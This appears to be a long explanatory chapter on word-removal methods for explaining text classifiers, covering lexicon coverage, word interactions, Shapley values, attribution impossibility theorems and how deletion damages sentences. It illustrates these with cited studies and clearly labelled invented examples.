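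CLadder is a fairer test because each question includes the probabilities needed to work out the answer, regardless of the variables' names. Among five smaller models, accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 points on smoking, but rose by 9 points on water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training about familiar causes. Some of the drop, however, comes from faulty word replacement. In one example, the program replaced "drinking" with "X2" but left "drink" unchanged, so the question asked whether "X2 coffee" raises the chance of an alarm, and the model had to infer that X2 meant drinking.

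These are reasoning tasks, and nouns may matter less when a model only has to decide whether a diner was happy.

A custom Empath category, such as one built from "wait" and "queue", can cover a theme's nouns, but only if the researcher has thought of the theme.

### Emotion without emotion words

A text can express a strong feeling without naming it. In *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), one story describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a man's photo beside a small urn. Most readers would recognize grief immediately. The only word that matched Keeman's word lists was "cold", which describes the coffee.

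Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 such stories and 96 neutral ones to test whether language models detect emotion without emotion words. Keeman tested six versions of Llama and Gemma with 1 to 9 billion parameters, training probes to tell the emotional stories from the neutral ones. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They reached an AUROC of about 1.000 in all six models. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random emotional story higher than a random neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5.

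Identifying which of eight emotions a story expressed was slightly harder. The probes scored between 0.933 and 0.989 on the stories, compared with 0.999 or more on texts that contained emotion words. Scores dropped most for the smallest models.

The probes might have learned to recognize vivid writing rather than emotion, so Keeman also tried them on 24 vivid passages without emotional content. In the model used for this check, the average estimated probability of emotion was 0.04, and the probe classified none of the passages as emotional. A probe shows only that the information is present in a model, and the model may not use it. Keeman therefore copied internal numbers from one story into the model's processing of another. In three of the models, this moved the answer toward the first story's emotion in 45% to 63% of attempts, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. These figures are for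 the layer of each model where copying worked best, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

Keeman then expanded the collection to 192 emotional stories, each paired with a neutral version, in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026). In one pair, a father looks through the papers for his daughter's college fund. In the version meant to convey rage, the balance is zero and his brother has signed six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by 4% after six automatic deposits. The two versions have almost the same length, characters and setting.

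No story names an emotion, but VADER's scores differed significantly between the emotional stories and their twins. Among the words VADER scores strongly, the most frequent in the collection were "hand" (40 occurrences), "block" (23) and "clean" (16), while "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. Keeman attributes the difference to words for events, such as "withdrawal" in the stories of financial betrayal and "died" in those of medical failure. But by Keeman's count, the median score was in the wrong direction for six of the eight emotions. It was slightly positive for rage and grief and clearly negative (−0.45) for amazement.

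A removal test could therefore delete some of VADER's words from these stories. If deleting "died" lowered a classifier's score for grief, that would be evidence that the classifier responds to deaths rather than to words for feelings. The NRC emotion lexicon would be even less useful. Its words made up 6.0% of the emotional stories and 7.1% of the neutral ones, so a researcher who used it would test a slightly smaller share of the words in the emotional stories, where there is more to explain.

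Keeman also ran an emotion classifier based on DistilRoBERTa, a small neural network that uses context. On average, it gave the emotional stories a 0.44 probability of being emotional and the neutral ones 0.24. Since the stories contained no emotion words, that difference must come from other words and the way they combine. The classifier identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5% of 90 texts that contained emotion words.

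The gap between 5.2% and 82.5% probably overstates how much the classifier relies on emotion words. It presumably labelled many of the stories neutral, given its average probability of 0.44, and a neutral label counts as wrong whatever the emotion. The 90 texts also came from another collection. Adding "furious" to the story about the college fund would have been a better test.

Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, came closer to that by rewriting existing texts. They started with Reddit comments and posts from a cancer forum whose emotion BERT had identified correctly. One of five students rewrote each text to express the same emotion less explicitly. After each attempt, the student saw BERT's confidence in the right answer, and stopped when BERT got it wrong or after four attempts.

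Some small changes had large effects. Replacing "thank you" with "shout out to you" in a comment about easy money lowered BERT's confidence in "gratitude" from 0.99 to 0.21. After the students removed "broken" from a post about a man whose wife had left him, BERT's confidence in "sadness" was 0.48. Replacing "stop being clean" with "pick up my old habits" then lowered it to 0.23. Neither phrase names a feeling, so a list of emotion words would have missed "stop being clean".

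Other models also did poorly on the rewritten texts. OPT-IML, a larger language model, had an F1 of 0.65 on the original Reddit test set and 0.15 on the rewritten one. BERT's score of about 5% means little, because the students rewrote the texts until BERT failed. This also makes the other models' results hard to interpret, since the students could keep any wording that made BERT fail, even if it had nothing to do with emotion words. Outside annotators checked a sample of 175 rewrites from each collection. Their agreement with the students about whether the rewrites kept the original meaning and emotion was good but not perfect.

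Keeman's probes worked well without emotion words, while the classifiers that Sosea and Caragea tested did badly. Training data may explain part of the difference. Probes that Keeman trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the stories without them, lower than probes trained on that kind of story. A classifier trained on comments like "I've never been this sad" probably relies more on words in the lexicon than one trained on subtler texts. The same lexicon could therefore cover most of the words that influence one classifier but few of those that influence another.

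### Listed words in another sense

A program that looks up words in a lexicon matches only their spelling, so it counts "like" as positive both in "I like it here" and in "the chicken tasted like cardboard", where "cardboard" is the complaint.

Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, checked how often such matches mislead, using a list of words that express certainty, such as "certainly", "always" and "everyone". The list flagged 547 sentences from interviews with the investor Ray Dalio. A language model then classified the same sentences in context and disagreed about 223 of them, or 40.8%. It labelled 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. The examples show several kinds of error:

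- In "a certain body", the word "certain" means "particular" and expresses no confidence.
- "Never absolutely totally confident" counted as very certain, although Dalio was saying the opposite.
- "Sort of clear" and "almost everything" contain a listed word that an unlisted one weakens.

The 40.8% figure concerns a different kind of list and only one speaker, so it is not an error rate for sentiment lexicons. No human checked the model's labels. The model had instructions to choose "neutral" when unsure, which may account for some of the 88.

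Chen also reports that negative words and words of certainty rose and fell together from month to month in Dalio's interviews, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation dropped to 0.21 when the language model classified the sentences instead. Two other published word lists gave nearly the same correlation as Chen's, so Chen blames word counting in general. The paper's formula could also explain the high correlation. As printed, it gives a month with five interviews about five times the score of a month with one, for every kind of word, so any two word counts would tend to rise together whatever the words meant. The language model's scores are percentages of sentences, so they don't rise just because a month has more interviews.

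In a leave-one-word-out test, matching a word in the wrong sense doesn't invalidate the result for a single review, because the test measures the effect of removing the word, whatever it means there. But it can distort the average across reviews. If "like" means "enjoy" in only a fifth of the reviews that contain it, the other reviews can dilute its average effect until the word looks unimportant. Reading 50 of the matches is usually enough to notice a problem of this size. A part-of-speech tagger can then separate the verb "like" from the preposition, but it wouldn't help with "a certain body" and "I am certain", where "certain" is an adjective both times.

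### Estimating what the list missed

The check that needs the least computation takes one extra run of the classifier per review. The researcher deletes all the words listed in the lexicon and compares the score with that of the full text. If the score hardly changes, the remaining words are enough to produce the decision. The listed words may still have influenced the original decision, because different sets of words can each be enough to produce it, but a table of the listed words' effects would be an incomplete explanation.

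Testing every word avoids the problem of coverage, but the researcher can then test fewer reviews with the same amount of computation. With 200-word reviews, testing every word in 500 of them takes about as much computation as testing eight listed words in each of 10,000. The results are also harder to interpret. When Geng and colleagues masked each word in turn for RoBERTa, neutral words and punctuation often received high scores. They called the method unreliable, but they were looking for words that make sense to people. RoBERTa may really have responded to the punctuation, and a researcher who wants to understand the model would need to know that.

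A random sample of unlisted words is a useful compromise. Suppose 1,000 reviews have 200 words each, eight of them listed, and the researcher also removes eight randomly chosen unlisted words from each review, one at a time. This takes 17 runs per review instead of 9. The researcher decides beforehand to call a word influential if removing it changes the log-odds by at least 0.5. The invented results are:

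| | Listed words | Unlisted words |
|---|---|---|
| Words per review | 8 | 192 |
| Words tested per review | 8 | 8 |
| Share that are influential | 30% | 1.5% |
| Estimated influential words per review | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The lexicon finds about 45% of the influential words, or 2.4/(2.4 + 2.9). It misses the rest because there are so many unlisted words, even though a listed word is 20 times as likely to be influential and the lexicon is therefore a good guide to where to look. With 8,000 unlisted words in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds is roughly 41% to 50%, or a little wider because words from the same review are not independent.

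The controls described earlier can't replace this sample because the researcher chooses them to resemble the listed words. They are mostly adjectives, so testing them gives little information about words like "but" or "soup". The sample's results must also be free of noise. If random variation in an online model's answers made 1% of unlisted words look influential, that would add 1.9 false cases per review.

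This kind of sample is better for estimating how much the lexicon missed than for finding which words it missed. Each unlisted word in a review has only a 4% chance of being selected, so if "valet" appears once in each of 12 reviews, the researcher will probably never remove it. The researcher is more likely to find missed words by sampling more heavily from a suspected group, such as nouns, but must then give those words less weight in the estimate to compensate.

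### Building a list from measured effects

The researcher can also let the model's behavior determine the list. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, tried something similar for moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. They started with 88 words that three expert dictionaries had in common, and revised the list in four steps:

1. Classify the same sentences with one of the dictionaries and with a language model.
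2. Add a point to a word's score for each sentence containing it that only the dictionary got right.
3. Subtract a point for each sentence containing it that only the language model got right.
4. Drop the words with negative scores, and add the top half of those with positive scores.

The revision added 44 words and removed 33, leaving 99. The fairness list gained "racist" and lost "justice" and "law". Putting word lists in the language model's prompt did not significantly improve its classifications, so there is no evidence that the revised list helped.

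The scoring has two further weaknesses when used for a removal test. A word gets credit for the whole sentence, so a harmless word that often appears beside "racist" would also score well. The new words also had to come from the chosen dictionary, so the procedure could not find words missing from it. Averaging each word's effect over a full scan would solve both problems.

Geng and colleagues did build lists from measured effects, by training classifiers on reviews and emotional texts and averaging each word's importance. They compared masking and SHAP with a much simpler method, which trains a small network that ignores word order and then gives it one word at a time. They judged the lists by how well they classified texts and by whether crowd workers found the top words reasonable:

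| Source of the list | F1, similar texts | F1, other texts | Frequent words judged reasonable | Words seen once judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, single words | 0.763 | 0.654 | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| DistilBERT, masking | 0.761 | 0.650 | 56.2% | 17.5% |
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 0.758 | 0.641 | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| RoBERTa, masking | 0.754 | 0.617 | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa, SHAP | 0.774 | 0.649 | 35.8% | 15.2% |

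The percentages are for positive and negative words, and frequent words are those that occurred at least five times in the training texts. All the lists scored well below the full RoBERTa model, which scored 0.851 on similar texts and 0.768 on others, because a list cannot account for context.

Neither measure shows whether a list contains the words that a classifier uses. A researcher looking for words like "spielberg" might be most interested in the ones that crowd workers rejected. The difference between frequent words and words seen once is more relevant. In every row, people found far fewer of the words seen once reasonable, which suggests that an effect measured in a single text is a poor basis for adding a word.

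A list made from one classifier may not suit another, either. The lists from models that use context differed substantially, with average correlations between 0.11 and 0.63, compared with 0.88 for the simpler models. A researcher who switches from DistilBERT to RoBERTa will therefore probably need to build a new list.

It is important to choose the words and test them on different reviews. The words with the largest average effects in one sample are partly there by luck, and measuring them again on the same reviews would repeat the luck. With N reviews of w words each, the researcher can scan every word in M of them and then test c candidates in each of the others:

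runs = M × (1 + w) + (N − M) × (1 + c)

With 10,000 reviews of 200 words each, scanning every word in 200 of them takes 40,200 runs. If the scan adds four candidate words per review to the eight from the lexicon, testing the other 9,800 reviews takes 127,400 more. The total is about 168,000 runs, compared with 90,000 for the lexicon alone and two million for a full scan. The scan will still miss most words that appear in fewer than one review in a hundred, because 200 reviews contain too few examples of them.

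## What goes wrong when words work together?

A leave-one-word-out test can miss words that matter, even if it tries every word in a review, because it removes them one at a time. Suppose a review calls the soup "awful" and the fish "terrible", and a classifier gives a review a score of 1 for "negative" if it contains either word and 0 otherwise. Removing either word leaves the other, so the score stays at 1. Because the words are redundant, the test gives each an effect of zero, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

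The opposite problem is dependence, where words matter only in combination. If "tourist trap" scores 1 but "tourist" and "trap" each score 0 alone, removing either word lowers the score by 1. These two effects add up to 2, but removing both words lowers the score by only 1.

For any two words, A and B, the interaction measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

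interaction = score(both) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither)

The interaction between "awful" and "terrible" is −1, and the interaction between "tourist" and "trap" is +1. A word's leave-one-word-out effect equals its effect on its own plus the whole interaction. Adding the leave-one-word-out effects of two words therefore counts their interaction twice.

### Redundancy in trained classifiers

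*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates redundancy with a small network whose output stays the same when either of its two inputs is set to zero. Real classifiers can behave similarly. In *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier labelled the film review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." as positive. When any one of its seven words was removed, including "entertaining", the classifier still labelled the review positive with a confidence of 1.0.

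Some of this apparent redundancy may come from the probability scale. If a review starts at a probability of 0.99 and two of its words each add 2.5 to the log-odds, the words don't interact on the log-odds scale. Yet removing one lowers the probability by only 10 points, while removing both lowers it by 59. All seven shortened reviews have a confidence of 1.0, but their log-odds could still differ considerably, so researchers should calculate interactions from log-odds where possible.

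*Explaining Explanations* (2020) found redundancy in DistilBERT with a method based on the model's derivatives rather than on deleting words. In a sentence with several negative adjectives about the same film, each adjective mattered less because of the others. This is one example, so it doesn't show how common such redundancy is.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) gives a rate, but for questions about long visual documents, not reviews. In 41–56% of the relevant cases, hiding one region of a document left the answer correct, while hiding every copy of the same fact made it wrong. A long review that makes the same complaint three times poses a similar problem.

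### The arithmetic of "not good"

Suppose a classifier gives these scores, where positive numbers mean praise:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| not good | −1 |
| good | +1 |
| not | 0 |
| neither | 0 |

Removing "not" changes the score from −1 to +1, so its word effect is −1 − 1 = −2. Removing "good" changes the score from −1 to 0, so its effect is −1 − 0 = −1. The effects add up to −3, although the whole phrase contributes only −1.

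A negative effect for "good" correctly describes what happens when someone deletes the word, even though it looks like a mistake. It doesn't mean that the classifier treats "good" as criticism in general. This is harder to see if the test is limited to a sentiment lexicon, because it would delete "good" but not "not".

*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) reports a similar case from an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. In "used to be my favorite", leave-one-word-out and three other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. The paper counts this as a failure because "favorite" is strongly positive in a simpler classifier. That judgment is right if the researcher wants to know what "favorite" contributes before "used to be" reverses it, but not if the researcher wants to know how deleting "favorite" would change the LSTM's output.

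### Shapley values

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a text classifier, the players are the words and the proceeds are the classifier's score. The calculation adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score from adding each word. The order only determines which words are present at each step, and the words keep their places in the sentence.

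| Order of adding | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to −1, the score of the phrase. With two words, each word's value is its effect on its own plus half the interaction, so the sum counts the interaction only once.

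For a text of n words, the formula is:

Shapley value of word i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of words that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of words in it, and v is the model's score when only those words are present. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, list four properties of these values:

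- They add up to the score of the full text (if the empty text scores zero).
- Two words that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, a word's value is the sum of its values for those two.
- A word that never changes the score gets zero.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied Shapley values to model predictions and called the method SHAP. The values are unique only once the researcher has decided how to score a text with missing words. Deleting the missing words can give different Shapley values from replacing them with mask symbols, even for the same review.

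### The cost of all those orderings

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of the words. Eight words have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, while 200 words have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The usual shortcut is to sample orderings:

1. Shuffle the words into a random order.
2. Run the model with none of them present, then add them one at a time and run it again after each addition.
3. Credit each change in the score to the word just added.
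4. Repeat with new orderings and average the results for each word.

As Mitchell and colleagues point out, one ordering gives a contribution for every word in an n-word text and takes n + 1 runs. With 100 orderings, a 200-word review takes 20,100 runs, compared with 201 for removing each word once. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings. In the "awful" and "terrible" example, each word contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The standard error is 0.05 with 100 orderings, and halving that takes 400 orderings.

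A simple improvement is to use each ordering together with its reverse. If words interact only in pairs, one ordering and its reverse give the exact values, because each pair appears once in each order. Interactions among three or more words still require more samples.

A lexicon makes the exact calculation practical. If a review has eight listed words, the researcher can keep all the other words in place and calculate Shapley values for those eight in 256 runs. Sampling 100 orderings would take 900 runs and be less accurate. The eight values add up to the effect of removing all the listed words together, so they don't account for the rest of the review.

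### What one number per word can't show

Shapley values fix the sum but can hide how the words combine. This table adds a pair of independent words, "bland" and "rude", each of which adds 0.5 to the score for "negative":

| Words | Relationship | Leave-one-word-out effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful, terrible | Redundant | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| tourist, trap | Dependent | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
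| bland, rude | Independent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All three pairs have the same Shapley values. A researcher can distinguish them by removing both words together and comparing the effect with the sum of the two leave-one-word-out effects. But with many words, redundancy in one part of a review can cancel dependence in another, so the sum may match the combined effect even though the words interact.

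A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. Removing "good" from "not good" changes the score, but "good" has a Shapley value of zero because the positive effect it has alone cancels the negative effect it has after "not". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs other models whose SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. A reader of those scores could conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as positive by itself, when it has learned that "never fails" is praise.

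### Removing pairs and whole categories

The most direct way to find an interaction is to remove two words together. In the invented review of superb food and awful service, the probability of "negative" was 0.85. It fell to 0.55 without "awful" and to 0.80 without "slow". Suppose it falls to 0.30 when both words are removed. In log-odds, the separate effects are 1.53 and 0.35, which add up to 1.88, but the joint effect is 2.58. The interaction is therefore 1.88 − 2.58 = −0.70, which means the two complaints are partly redundant. Removing both also flips the label, which neither removal did alone.

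The sign of an interaction depends on which class the researcher tracks. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) reports a positive interaction between "stopped" and "mediocre" in a review that BERT classified as negative. Both words lowered the score for "positive", but together they lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction indicates redundancy. The paper also reports a strong positive interaction between "not" and "bad", this time reflecting negation, in a review classified as positive where most words had negative scores of their own. Researchers need the separate effects as well as the interaction to distinguish redundancy from negation.

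Eight candidate words form 28 pairs, so testing every word and pair takes 37 runs, including one on the full text. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs. Pairing each lexicon word only with its neighbours and with any negators in the same sentence takes fewer runs, but it would miss a complaint repeated in another paragraph.

Removing words in pairs isn't always enough to reveal their effect. If "superb", "wonderful" and "best" can each support a positive verdict alone, removing any two of them doesn't change the verdict. The researcher can address this in one run by deleting a whole lexicon category, such as all of a review's positive words or all its words from an Empath category, and comparing the change with the sum of the single-word effects. Removing positive and negative words separately is better, since their effects can cancel. The result measures the effect of the category as a whole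 and doesn't identify the words responsible.

### Interactions in longer texts

Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to test. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words. SPEX avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It masks carefully chosen sets of words, runs the model on each masked text, and uses a technique from error-correcting codes to work out which combinations explain the changes. Kang and colleagues applied it to inputs with about 1,000 parts, but they acknowledge that it can fail if many interactions matter.

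Given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP ranked the two occurrences of "trolley" as contributing most to the error. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which a list of single words would not have revealed. This combination suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

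SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five words in a 100-word text. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this by a factor of about ten. They ran the model on randomly masked texts, trained a set of decision trees to predict its scores, and extracted the interactions from the trees. This works because large combinations that matter usually contain smaller ones that matter too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the smaller combinations they checked were also among the most important.

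Testing only the words with large leave-one-word-out effects would miss "awful" and "terrible", which both have effects of zero in the full review. Random masking can still detect them because it sometimes removes one, and the other's effect can then be measured on its own.

### The smallest set that flips the label

Another approach is to look for the fewest words whose removal changes the label. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits Martens and Provost with an early version for documents, published in 2014. For a linear classifier, the researcher can simply rank the words by their contribution to the predicted class and remove them from the top until the label flips.

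This shortcut can fail for a neural network. If "awful" and "terrible" are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, so both rank below words that barely matter. A search that tries each word alone, then every pair, then every set of three will find a smallest set if one exists. *CREDENCE* (2023) uses this order to remove sentences from documents in a search engine, which leaves fewer combinations to try than removing words would. With 200 words, trying all sets of up to three takes more than 1.3 million runs. With eight lexicon words, trying every set takes only 255 runs, plus one for the full text.

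Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to delete words from hotel reviews that had ratings for rooms, service, value and location. The network received a reward only if the deletions changed the classifier's predicted rating, and the reward was larger when it deleted fewer words. Another term in the training objective favoured deleting or keeping neighbouring words together. The network often picked out phrases about the relevant aspect of the hotel, but it was not guaranteed to find the smallest set of words that would change the prediction.

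They found that an LSTM required more deletions than a memory network, another kind of classifier, and took this as evidence that the memory network was better. But the search may have worked less well on the LSTM. The LSTM also predicted the five-point room rating correctly only 29.8% of the time, so many of the deleted phrases explained wrong predictions.

There may be several smallest sets of words that change the output when masked. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) looked for words that made language models continue a prompt with toxic text. For the prompt "Then, and only then, do we suspect that Hillary might just be", 19 of 100 continuations were toxic for both LLaMA and OLMo. Masking "Hillary" reduced this to zero for both models. For LLaMA, so did masking either "suspect" or "just" alone, while for OLMo the paper lists those two words only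 as a pair. Reporting only one of these sets would make the other words look irrelevant.

A flipping set also depends on which words the search may remove. In "not good", removing "not" changes the score from −1 to +1. If the search may remove only lexicon words, it can remove "good" but not "not", so it can't make the score positive.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can't reliably answer even a simple question, such as whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases. The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

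- A complete method gives numbers that add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- A linear method treats features separately when the model does. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input.

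The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the example, and some baseline values lie outside the range being asked about. Second, the possible models are flexible enough to behave in either of the ways being compared within that range, and to follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. If a rule recognizes falling outputs at least 80% of the time, whatever the model, then for some models with rising outputs the rule is right at most 20% of the time.

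The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the model's output at the example minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the model far from the example changes that average without affecting how the model behaves near the example. A model whose output rises near the example can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls.

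The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that SHAP fails on a typical classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Under the theorem, this kind of inference can be wrong.

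The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-word-out, because the method isn't complete. Its effects for "not good" add up to −3, while those of a complete method would add up to −1. The theorem also assumes continuous features, but a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof extends to discrete features, but only those with more than a few possible values.

Shapley values for words still have a related weakness. With two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of its effects with the other word present and absent. A value of zero could come from an effect of −1 with the other word present and +1 with it absent, as it does for "good", or the reverse, so you can't tell from the value whether deleting the word from the full text would raise or lower the score.

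A leave-one-word-out test measures how deleting one word changes the model's output by running the model on the shortened text. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. Their example with ten continuous features takes about 20,000 runs. Deleting one word takes one extra run, but the result applies only to that deletion.

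Another theorem does limit what leave-one-word-out can offer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when equally good models can rank correlated features differently, no ranking can match each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. Words like "superb" and "delicious" tend to appear in the same reviews, so a researcher who wants a ranking that stays the same after retraining may have to report them as tied.

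## Does deleting a word test the word or the damage to the sentence?

Deleting "awful" from "the service was awful and slow" leaves "the service was and slow", which hardly any customer would write. If the classifier's score for "negative" then falls, the cause may be the loss of "awful" or the broken grammar. Researchers call such a text an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on.

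Deleting a word can also change what the text means. Without "not", "the soup was not good" becomes praise, so a classifier that switches from "negative" to "positive" has labeled both sentences correctly. The switch shows that the output depends on "not", as it should, and isn't evidence that the classifier relies too much on the word. Repairing the grammar doesn't solve this problem, because the repaired sentence can still deserve a different label from the original.

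### Finding the right label for the edited text

To interpret a flip, researchers can show people the edited reviews without the originals and ask them to label each one. Suppose removing "awful" flips the classifier's label in 100 reviews, and readers agree with the new label in 80 of them. Only the other 20 could be mistakes caused by the edit. If removing "Tuesday" flips a label and readers see no difference between the two versions, the classifier is relying on a word that shouldn't affect the label.

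Sometimes the output stays the same after a deletion when it should change. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers questions about a passage. The passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised, and the system correctly answered "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", the question no longer specifies a team, but the system gave the same answer with about the same confidence. A leave-one-word-out test would give "Broncos" an effect near zero. This is accurate, since the system's answer did not depend on the word, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the question can be answered without it.

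### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng and colleagues used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the smallest estimated effect for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about passages were reduced to an average of 2.3 words.

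People understood little of the reduced texts. Their score on the questions about passages fell from 80.6 to 31.7, although the system's answers did not change. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a reduced text and one with words removed at random, they picked each about equally often.

The ranking of words was also unstable. In one question, "advertisement" had the largest leave-one-word-out effect, but removing one supposedly unimportant word made its effect the smallest.

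Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. They trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The reduced questions then averaged 5.0 words and people scored 51.6 on them, while the system's accuracy on full questions did not fall. These systems are older than BERT, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. But an effect near zero in a word-removal test may still mean either that the text didn't need the word or that the model is too confident about incomplete text.

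### Five ways to take out "awful"

Deletion is one of several ablation operators, or ways of taking a word out. The next table shows invented scores for five of them, applied to the earlier review, "The food was superb but the service was awful and slow". The blank stands for a mask symbol.

| Operator | End of the review | Probability of "negative" | Effect of "awful" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
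| None | was awful and slow | 0.85 | | |
| Deletion | was and slow | 0.55 | 0.30 | What is the output for the same text without the word? |
| Mask symbol | was ___ and slow | 0.66 | 0.19 | What is the output when the word is hidden but its place is visible? |
| Neutral substitute | was casual and slow | 0.70 | 0.15 | How much does "awful" add compared with a mild word? |
| Synonym | was terrible and slow | 0.84 | 0.01 | Does the output depend on this particular word or on its meaning? |
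| Language-model replacements | Several versions, averaged | 0.81 | 0.04 | How much does "awful" add compared with the words likely to appear there? |

All five effects can be correct, because they compare "awful" with different things. The small effect in the synonym row shows that "terrible" would have influenced the classifier about as much as "awful" did, not that "awful" hardly matters.

None of the rows separates the loss of the word from the damage to the grammar. Deleting "awful and" would help, because it leaves a normal sentence, "the service was slow". If that sentence scored 0.68, the effect would be 0.17, and much of the 0.30 from deleting "awful" alone would probably be due to the damaged grammar. This test takes only one extra run, but a program needs a parser or a person to find phrases it can remove without breaking the grammar.

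### Replacements from a language model

The last row uses a method that Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed to avoid broken text. BERT suggests words for the gap and gives each a probability. The researcher then runs the classifier on each version and averages the scores:

score without the word = Σ P(replacement, given the rest of the text) × score(text with that replacement)

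In the invented review, the suggestions might be "terrible" (40%), "rude" (30%), "awful" itself (20%) and "friendly" (10%). If the classifier's scores for these versions are 0.84, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.60, their weighted average is 0.81.

To show why they wanted an alternative, Kim and colleagues use the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier scored it 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered the score to 0.890, a log-odds effect of 1.75, which would be large even for a sentiment word and is implausible for a comma. Replacing the comma with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gave 0.457. But BERT assigned "not" a probability of 0.2% in that position, so it lowers the weighted average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

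Across 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral scored an average of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol. Kim and colleagues took the lower score as a sign that the method was better. But *Double Trouble* shows that the method gives any easily guessed word a score near zero, whether or not the classifier uses it. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the method nearly always replaced "hot" with itself. The word's score stayed near zero even after the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer. Many neutral words are easy to guess, so their low scores may have the same cause. *Double Trouble* found no evidence that the method is better than plain deletion.

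### How much damage does one deletion do?

*Double Trouble* also measured how much deleting words lowers a BERT classifier's accuracy. Deleting one word lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on pairs of sentences and 1.1 on much longer texts. These figures include cases where the deleted word was essential, so the average harm from broken grammar alone is probably smaller. Deleting about half of the words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

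That is reassuring for leave-one-word-out tests, at least on average. The score can still shift without the label changing, as it did for the comma. It is less reassuring for Shapley values and for deleting whole lexicon categories, because both can remove many words at once.

Deleting a word also moves every later word forward and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both effects by leaving the token in place and blocking the model's attention to it, so the model can't use it when processing the other words. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most online services don't have.

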